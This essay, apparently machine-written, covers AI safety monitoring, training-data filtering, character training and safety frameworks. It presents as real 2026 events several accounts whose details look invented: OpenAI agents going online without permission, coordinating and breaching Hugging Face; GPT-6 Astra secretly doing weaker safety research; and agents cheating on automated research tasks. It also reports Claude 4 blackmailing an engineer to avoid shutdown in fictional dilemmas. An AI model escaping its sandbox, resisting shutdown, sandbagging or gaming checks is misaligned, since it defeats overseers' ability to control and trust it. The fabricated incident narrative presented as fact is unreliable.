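OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitors did not cover all training and other work in which models used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on its largest training runs because it considered these the riskiest work, a judgement that turned out to be wrong.

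People also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents going online without permission and contacting one another. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the team's finding was, and the evaluations resumed. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its own models were involved only after an ordinary security alert on 19 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response. More monitoring alone might not have been enough, because an alarm helps only if it reaches somebody who understands it and can stop the work.

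OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is believable, but it probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because OpenAI's researchers have since used what they learned from the incident to make it better at recognising the behaviour involved. The monitor OpenAI had in early July might have raised the alarm later or given staff a less obvious warning.

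OpenAI reran the hacking tasks with the safeguards that had been missing, namely the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. Its model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could then fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had already paid to build these protections, so if sunk costs had driven its decisions, it should have wanted to use them everywhere.

### An alarm with a time limit

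OpenAI announced a new monitoring system and a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company denied the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. OpenAI had also found that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

The new system starts with activation classifiers, which check every token the model generates, much as the probes in Anthropic's classifiers do. If they detect something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. These examine the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available, and the whole sequence of events for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

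OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore keep running for up to an hour after the system detects a problem. That is a long time for software, but much less than the weeks that passed after the warnings in May. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut down the activity automatically.

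Under the second time limit, work stops unless somebody can show that the signs are not serious. In May and July, when staff were unsure, work continued because nobody with enough authority had concluded that the signs were serious. The new rule also makes it easier for an engineer to halt an expensive training run, since she can follow a procedure instead of defending a personal judgment.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, though the figure varies a lot. Anthropic estimated about 1% for its newest misuse classifiers, but those judge one exchange at a time, while OpenAI's investigators may have to review everything an agent did over many hours.

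This is largely a running cost, unlike the $8 million that the invented company had already spent on its filter. OpenAI would stop paying most of it once it had a cheaper monitor that worked as well, so it has a reason to replace the current system.

The system now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. For Astra, it covers all tool use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company paused work that did not meet the new requirements until staff could make it comply.

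OpenAI also gave the public version of Astra a similar monitor, which can stop tasks automatically. It warned users that false positives, another drawback of monitoring, would sometimes interrupt their legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a developer runs through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops.

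### Astra and recurrent depth

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Both OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Days before the release, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, which might make its reasoning less visible.

Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that recurrent depth sends tokens through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. In the earlier example, a model with 60 layers needed at least ten passes to do 600 steps. If its designers make it repeat a block of 20 layers ten times, each pass contains 40 + (20 × 10) = 240 steps, so the model could finish in three passes. It can then do more of the work between tokens, where there is no text for a monitor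 to read.

The technique is attractive because it can save a lot of money. Kahn reports that, in some studies, models built this way performed as well as ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power.

Several safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had led Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He said a lack of written reasoning "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra, since competitors might use the technique more heavily until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

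Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as quoted in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). He did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki and his colleagues said they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI was also confident that architectural changes had not caused the drop in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Pachocki promised to share more about the design later, so at the time outsiders largely had to rely on the company's account.

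The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Pachocki, Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, another critic, had all co-written the 2025 position paper and thought monitoring was worth protecting. The fear of setting a precedent doesn't depend on whether recurrent depth caused Astra's problem, because other companies could copy the technique without OpenAI's limits and end up with unreadable models.

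Pachocki, though, expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a call on which he told reporters much the same. If he is right about the cause, the outlook for monitoring is in one way worse, because an agreement to avoid recurrent depth would slow the decline without stopping it.

### What could take its place

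Tomek Korbak, who had joined OpenAI after the position paper, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was a core part of the company's strategy against misbehaving models and "has no good substitute now". He said he and his colleagues would investigate why monitoring was getting harder and try to reverse the trend.

In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's system card, Pachocki calls this monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its training has worked. He writes that the company is becoming less able to rely on it. One reason is that agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other agents and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Another is that models can now do much more without writing out any reasoning.

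Pachocki hopes to recover some of what OpenAI has lost, and to combine reading the model's written reasoning with monitors trained on its internal activity. OpenAI's new system already does this in a basic way, because its first stage uses the model's activations. But Greenblatt's investigators needed to explain why a model did something, which is harder than detecting suspicious activity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, meaning training a model to act as people intend, the "primary lever" against misbehaviour, and describes monitoring as an additional layer. The company hopes that future models will never set off the monitors. It has some evidence of progress from a test based on the hardest tasks in the July evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra did not try in any run.

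That is a big improvement on behaviour OpenAI already knew to look for. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in tests doesn't prove a model is reliable elsewhere. Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, some of the drop could reflect how much of that reasoning it had access to.

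Alignment and monitoring therefore can't fully substitute for each other. Better training makes misbehaviour rarer, but a company still needs to find out whether the training worked, which has been one of monitoring's main uses. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this.

### Three problems with different remedies

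The July failure was a gap in coverage, since OpenAI had a working monitor but had not extended it to the tests that went wrong. Nobody seems to have preferred an older tool, and the company changed its rules within about a month of discovering the failure. Its priorities may have reflected an older assumption that a model becomes dangerous mainly when people outside the company use it, which was reasonable when models were too weak to break out of a test. This kind of path dependence can leave a gap even if nobody is attached to a particular tool.

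Astra's reduced readability is a different problem, because the monitor can run everywhere and still provide less information. OpenAI has to make its models' reasoning more informative, find another source of evidence, or limit what it lets the models do.

OpenAI put much more computing power into monitoring just as one of the main things it monitors became less informative. This isn't lock-in, because the answer to the first of the four questions, whether a better method was available, is no by Korbak's account. It also isn't escalation of commitment to a failing course of action, although it could look that way from outside, because monitoring still catches a good deal.

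Monitoring written reasoning could become lock-in if researchers developed a better way to audit models from their internal activity and OpenAI was slow to adopt it. By then, the company would have years of published scores based on written reasoning, staff who knew how to read it, and alert rules that depended on it. OpenAI could reuse much of this. It says its 2025 evaluations could also test monitors based on a model's internal workings, and its alert rules would work with any reliable alarm. The scores would be harder to carry over. Users of Perspective had this problem when they wanted to compare new results with old ones.

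### When protecting the monitor does harm

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that firm commitments to preserve written reasoning in its current form, so that it can be monitored, might rule out better safety methods. Their example was process supervision, in which developers grade the reasoning as well as the result. They thought it plausible, though far from clear, that this could make models behave substantially better.

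As a made-up example, suppose a model does something harmful in 10 of every million tasks, and its monitor catches 90% of these cases. Grading the reasoning would cut the harmful cases to 4 per million but also make the reasoning less revealing.

| | Harmful cases | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning left alone | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Reasoning graded, monitor slightly weaker | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.8 |
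| Reasoning graded, monitor much weaker | 4 | 70% | 2.8 | 1.2 |

A rule against grading the reasoning would be a mistake if the monitor's success rate fell only to 80%, but right if it fell to 70%. A developer who looked only at the number of alarms couldn't tell these cases apart, because alarms would fall by about two thirds in both. That would look like success, even though more harm would get through in the second case. The developer would need another way to count harmful cases, such as planting known examples and checking how many the monitor finds.

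Protecting the monitor can also be expensive. If recurrent depth saves 50% of the computing power, a company that rejects it would pay twice as much for the same performance. If it saves 90%, the company would pay ten times as much. Both far exceed the 20% that OpenAI spends on monitoring, and a company that gave up the technique alone would be at a serious disadvantage. Kokotajlo therefore wants an industry-wide standard, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI argues for shared limits on how difficult models may become to monitor.

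OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit "without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. This condition avoids the problem Korbak and colleagues described, because the company could give up readable reasoning once it had other evidence that a model was safe. How much the commitment restrains OpenAI depends on where the company sets the limit and who decides whether the new evidence is good enough.

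For now, developers seem more likely to give up readable reasoning too early than to keep it too long. OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, and any company that pays for computing power has a reason to try recurrent depth. Korbak said in his talk that most policies for protecting this kind of monitoring involve complicated trade-offs, but he saw no significant drawbacks to measuring how well it works and using the results in decisions about training and release.

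## Whether better methods were delayed: training data, character and automated research

Keeping an old safeguard does harm only if it holds back a better one. Two methods could reduce the need for filters and monitors. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from the text a model learns from, or train the model's character so that it behaves well even when nobody is checking. By December 2026 both methods had produced good results in tests, but neither was ready to replace filters and monitors. AI systems can also now do some safety research, which could greatly reduce the work of building new safeguards, though it may not much reduce the work of checking that they are reliable.

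### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

OpenAI was already filtering training images in 2022. It removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train its image generator DALL·E 2, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce them. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* also reports that filtering amplified biases in the data, so OpenAI had to change how much weight some of the remaining images carried in training. OpenAI extended the same filtering algorithms for DALL·E 3, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

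Dangerous text is harder to remove because knowledge that helps someone alter a virus can also help make a vaccine. In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested removing dangerous biology text from training data in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers, most of them from the research group EleutherAI or Britain's AI Security Institute, wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A filter around such a model is little use because people can leave it out, and a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo safety training.

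The researchers first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A text search then cleared about 92% of the training documents because they contained too few of these terms, and flagged the rest. In the strictest version of the filter, the researchers dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, used for the last stage of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

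O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. In a test that scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Its effect wore off quickly even when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

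However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a web search. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Retraining for 10,000 steps is not a great obstacle, since it took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training material, because the harmless collection used in their attack cost its makers more than $200,000, including the test questions. They tested only small models that were weaker than others of their size.

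Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Two other teams found that removing toxic and other harmful text sometimes made a model easier to trick, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information from a small set of documents to describe a laboratory technique, but can be abusive or comply with a harmful request without having read any particular text. If they are right, better training data could replace some filters against weapons knowledge, but not monitors for cheating or sabotage.

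Anthropic published its own study the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every training document with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and compared models trained on the filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering reduced accuracy on questions related to weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The filtered model was not significantly worse at other subjects. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the dangerous material, so the result doesn't show how much of that knowledge filtering would remove from a leading model.

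Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be that a classifier can do well on sample documents and still filter training data poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, was the most accurate classifier on sample documents that a model had written for the test. Yet when they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They could learn this only by training a model. A company can retrain the classifier around a product in weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a mistake in the training data usually lasts until the company trains its next model.

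### Why the published work came so late

OpenAI's image filtering shows that the idea was familiar by 2022, so a three-year wait for results on weapons knowledge looks suspicious. Habit is one possible explanation. O'Brien and colleagues write that researchers have struggled to build lasting safeguards into models, perhaps partly because they focused on changing models after the main training.

But cost could explain the same pattern. A university team can alter a finished model on a few chips, while testing a data filter means training several models from scratch. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, gave this as the reason such work is rare in public research, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She said AI companies could afford such experiments but avoid describing their training data because they fear helping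 competitors and copyright trouble.

Secrecy makes the delay look longer than it was. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered out hazardous biological knowledge by reusing earlier work, and Biderman pointed to hints that it had also filtered the data for GPT-4o, its 2024 model. OpenAI was therefore probably using the method at least a year before the two studies appeared. Other developers have mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

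Researchers also lacked a good way to measure success until 2024, when another team released the collection of documents and questions that both studies used. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer to its biology questions gave a score of 46%, and they had to remove questions that models could answer without knowing the subject. Demand for the research was also lower before 2025, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began warning that their new models might soon, or might already, give amateurs serious help with such weapons.

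The companies don't look very locked in to their early tools. OpenAI had invested in content filters for years and still seems to have filtered training data early. Anthropic's best data filter was a version of the classifier it had developed to screen Claude's conversations, so its earlier spending on classifiers made the new method easier to try. Habit may have slowed academic research, but to distinguish its effect from that of cost, we would need to find researchers who could afford to train models from scratch and chose not to.

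### Why companies still need classifiers

Anthropic did not rely solely on whatever it removed from the training data of its 2026 models. Fable 5 still needed its biology classifiers. It was also good at predicting changes to a virus's outer shell without being trained for that task, and filtering training data cannot remove a skill if no document teaches it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI developers, says in its report on safeguards that models can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something dangerous, and that removing everything that might contribute would ruin them for medicine and security work. It says developers rely more on safeguards they apply after training because they can put these in place and assess them more reliably. The Forum represents these developers, but the Fable 5 case supports its explanation.

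A less drastic option is to keep the knowledge in the model and control who can reach it. Anthropic's research blog lists a 2026 study, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, on confining sensitive knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler method, in which a company filters the model's training data and then lets trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. They found that a filtered model can use information supplied to it, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but would be an advantage here. Either method could serve the vaccine researchers whom Anthropic now has to verify before giving them its less restricted model, though the company would still have to decide whom to trust.

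### Training a model's character

A model with a good enough character wouldn't want to help with an attack or cheat on a task, so it would need less supervision. Anthropic has reported progress towards this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

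They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough when people mostly chatted with it, but Claude 4 could also act on a computer. In unfamiliar situations, it seems to have behaved like the AIs in the science fiction it had learned from.

This resembles Arthur's FORTRAN example, but it is closer to second-degree path dependence than to lock-in, because Anthropic didn't know about the problem until it tested Claude 4, and it changed the training afterwards.

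Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas.

| Extra training | Amount of text (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the model behaving well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also giving its ethical reasons | 30 | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | 1% |
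| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

Training the model on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even when the examples closely resembled the test. Examples that included reasons worked much better. Examples of advice to other people worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, but used only about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice also mattered, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

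In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

They also warn against training a model on cases that resemble its safety test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike the test. Such training can make a safety test less informative without making the model much safer. A company that relied on the score might remove a monitor it still needed.

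Anthropic still saw a need for monitors after these results. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is now working on monitors that read a model's internal activity. Lindsey considers this work urgent because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning.

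These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that good training can carry over from advice to a few kinds of fictional dilemma, while Lindsey described how training affects models across a much wider range of work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) similarly thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

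On this evidence, it would be a mistake for a company to replace its filters and monitors with character training. The answer to the first of the four questions, whether a better method was available, is therefore no if character training is considered as a substitute. It is valuable as an addition, and Anthropic adopted it while keeping its classifiers.

### Did filters take resources from the alternatives?

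Early tools could also be indirectly to blame if the alternatives aren't ready because companies put their money and researchers into filters. Something similar happened with pesticides, where most research money went to chemicals. The Frontier Model Forum's explanation could describe such a cycle, in which companies prefer safeguards they can assess, so they improve those safeguards and the ways of assessing them, and the alternatives fall further behind.

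Reviews that sort companies' safety papers by topic, such as one by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2024, can show what companies choose to publish but are a poor guide to what they spend. An engineer who spends a year retraining a classifier may publish nothing, while a small team studying a new idea may publish five papers. Research on training data is especially likely to be missing, for the reasons Biderman gave. Estimates of staff numbers avoid some of these problems but are rough. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering models, without breaking the figure down by company.

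Even perfect staffing figures wouldn't show whether filters delayed other defences. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers, 10 of them working on filters, and three years later has 200, with 60 on filters. The share working on everything else has fallen from 80% to 70%, but their number has risen from 40 to 140. Without filters, the company might have hired even more people for that other work. But income from products that the filters made safe enough to sell may have paid for the 100 researchers added there. To tell which happened, one would need to know which projects the company turned down and why.

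In the one clear case of a company moving people, Anthropic reassigned staff to Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before launch. That must have slowed some other work, but the teams they left may not have been developing alternatives to filters. The launch deadline also explains the decision better than past spending does.

Interpretability teams at two companies have also turned to more immediate problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic. This could delay a deeper understanding of models that would eventually make better safeguards possible. But the Anthropic team's new work includes monitors that could replace older text-based ones, so the shift may speed up some better safeguards while delaying others.

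### Safety research at four dollars an hour

If AI could do the research, a company might not have to choose between maintaining its old tools and developing new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could do such research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks, in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

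Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw how the model scored on three to five tests, shared the result with the other agents and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

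An agent could not succeed by doing well on only one test, because its score was the geometric mean of its improvements. For two tests, this is the square root of the product of the two improvements. A method that closes 64% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 36% on the other scores √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48. A method that closes the whole gap on one test and none of it on the other scores zero.

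For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate week-long experiment, agents reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven problems with human ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unfair, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Still, giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

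An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. One person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

The agents changed how models behave rather than building filters. But a classifier is also a trained model that developers can score on tests, so a similar process should be able to produce one. This would reduce the work of building and tuning a replacement, which is one obstacle to switching.

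### Cheap to build, expensive to prove

The ten problems were suitable for automation because researchers had already built public tests for them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research in general is "enormously challenging". When agents in the study worked towards only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Monitors also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of their work, for instance by resubmitting the same method hoping to score higher by chance or by hiding their use of forbidden data. The researchers needed a working monitor to exclude these cases.

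AI is much less dependable at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, in 92 pairs for which experienced researchers had given their preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. Random guessing would average 50%, and with so few pairs it would reach 60% about one time in 25.

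Both people and models might do better with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 seemed to have done little reasoning and no web searches. Experts also disagreed on nearly a quarter of the pairs, even after Baig and colleagues had discarded judgments that the experts weren't confident about. A company can't yet rely on a model to choose between an old safeguard and several possible successors, and its own experts may not agree either.

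The effect of cheaper building on lock-in therefore depends on the other costs of switching. The imaginary company from the first section could save $4.5 million over three years with a better filter, but switching cost $6 million, so it kept the old one. Suppose AI cuts the cost of building the new filter by 90% and leaves the cost of testing and gathering evidence unchanged. If each made up $3 million of the original cost, switching now costs $3.3 million and the company should switch. If building made up only $1 million and testing and evidence $5 million, switching still costs $5.1 million and the company should keep the old filter.

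AI can also help gather evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic has tested its classifiers on machine-written attacks. Anthropic also had people attack the classifiers, because attackers find methods that the designers of a test haven't thought of.

Companies also need to know that the AI doing the research is trying. They can't assume this after GPT-6 Astra did weak work on safety research without disclosing it. If a company asked such a model to build a better classifier and got a poor one, it could wrongly conclude that no better classifier was available than the one it already had.

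## Safety frameworks and laws: fixing the tool or fixing the result

Cheaper research could give a company a better safeguard, but the company can't retire the old one while a rule still requires it. Forced password changes lasted partly because standards and contracts required them. The rules that AI companies and governments have written for the most capable models mostly avoid this problem by limiting how much risk a company may create and letting it choose its own safeguards. But this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has complied, and it lets a company relax its standard without changing the rule's wording.

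### Naming a tool or setting a limit

A regulator that wants to stop chatbots from helping people break into computers could require every company to run a trained classifier on every request. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon by looking at the system's settings and sending a few test requests. But the rule would still require a classifier after a better defence became available. A company that switched to activation probes would have to keep paying to run the classifier as well, or persuade the regulator that a probe counts as a classifier.

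The regulator could instead require that no more than one attack in 100,000 succeeds. Companies could then use whatever works best, but checking compliance would be much harder. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts if none succeeded, or about 474,000 if one did. In the tests of Anthropic's newer classifiers, attackers made about 198,000 attempts and had one serious success. The best estimate is therefore 5 successes per million attempts, which is below the limit of 10 per million, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 24 per million.

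Real documents contain rules of both types, along with rules about procedure. The table gives examples from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), and from the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, quotes several clauses of Anthropic's policy.

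| Document | Clause | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The result |
| Preparedness Framework | Access to models needs "strong multi-factor authentication" | The tool |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | The higher security standard must stop "state-level adversaries" from stealing a model | The result |
| Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI must assess the framework at least every 12 months | The procedure |

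OpenAI's rules for computer security name many specific practices, such as logging access and keeping staff on call around the clock. Naming them does little harm while experts agree that they work, but that agreement can change, as it did with password expiry. The rules on misuse of the models, where methods change fastest, name hardly any tools.

### How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats safeguards

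The Preparedness Framework covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It currently tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model has High capability if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development as well.

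OpenAI staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose a safeguard, decide how to measure it, and set a target for how well it must perform. They record all this, along with any remaining risk, in a Safeguards Report. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision.

An appendix to OpenAI's framework suggests safeguards, including classifiers, monitors, identity checks and the removal of dangerous knowledge from training data. OpenAI writes that these examples "should not be construed as a definitive checklist". The framework therefore avoids locking the company into particular safeguards. OpenAI could replace a classifier with filtered training data without amending the framework, as long as it judged the risk low enough.

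The clauses on reassessment are less helpful because the arrival of a better safeguard doesn't trigger them. OpenAI has to reassess if a change to a model, or to what users can do with it, means that the existing report no longer applies, or if it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected". It could keep an adequate classifier for years while a much better one was available and still comply, because the rule requires only enough protection.

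OpenAI also notes that "many safeguards can be reused across different deployments", so most releases may need little new testing. This saves much work but favours the old tool. Suppose a new classifier needs $3 million of testing before its first release, while updating the evidence for the old one costs $200,000. A team launching in six weeks will probably keep the old one and do the same at the next launch. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they could delay a worthwhile replacement for years.

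The framework requires a review at least once a year, and the 2025 version includes a log of twelve changes. Two of them concern methods that OpenAI had come to think were poor. OpenAI used to judge safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. It now calls this a "flawed approach" and assesses each safeguard separately. It also gave less priority to safety drills in favour of continuous testing by attackers. So a framework's testing methods can become outdated, as tools can, and OpenAI was able to change them.

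### What Europe and California require

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how the company meets its legal duties. The document is both the public safety framework required by California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and a summary of the one required by the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says it still bases its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, on the Preparedness Framework.

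The newer document has a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. OpenAI commits to keeping risks at "acceptable levels", but not to using a particular filter. Most of the detail concerns when OpenAI must review or report something.

| Event | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|
| It puts a new model on the European market | Send a report to the EU's AI Office by that date |
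| Something has "materially undermined" the case that a model's risks are acceptable | Reassess the risks and update the report as appropriate |
| Six months pass | Decide whether the reports on its most capable models need an update |
| Twelve months pass | Assess the whole framework |
| It makes a material change to the framework | Publish the change and the reasons within 30 days |

At the six-month check, OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. But a filter can get worse over time even if the model stays the same, as attackers learn to get around it. OpenAI would still have to act if it had reasonable grounds to think that its safety case no longer held, but somebody would have to notice the problem first, and the regular check might not help them.

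The factors that can prompt OpenAI's yearly assessment include "new approaches to mitigations and safeguards", which the Preparedness Framework's clauses on reassessment leave out. The assessment therefore gives staff a regular occasion to ask whether a better method has become available. However, it concerns the adequacy of the framework, so staff could conclude that the wording is fine without comparing any tools.

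One tool does appear in the definition of a risk. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by how likely people are to lose control of them, and the second tier includes the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. If monitors that read a model's activations replaced those that read its reasoning, this definition would refer to an outdated test. The problem is small for now, since OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory and can revise them. But it shows how a tool can get into a rule meant to be about results, because people often describe a danger in terms of the instrument they use to detect it.

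Europe has partly addressed the difficulty of checking results. According to TNW, each report to the AI Office must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. An official can then check whether answers the company scored as harmless really were. Five samples could expose a badly designed test but would probably miss an occasional error. If a company had wrongly scored one answer in 20, there would be a 77% chance that all five samples had been scored correctly.

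### How Anthropic amended its scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases the protection a model needs on the model's abilities. The 2025 version defined its security standards by the type of attacker the company had to keep out, which left engineers free to change their methods. It took a similar approach to the danger that a model might pursue its own goals. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to present a case explaining "how we have mitigated these risks to acceptable levels", and could cite monitoring or other safeguards as evidence.

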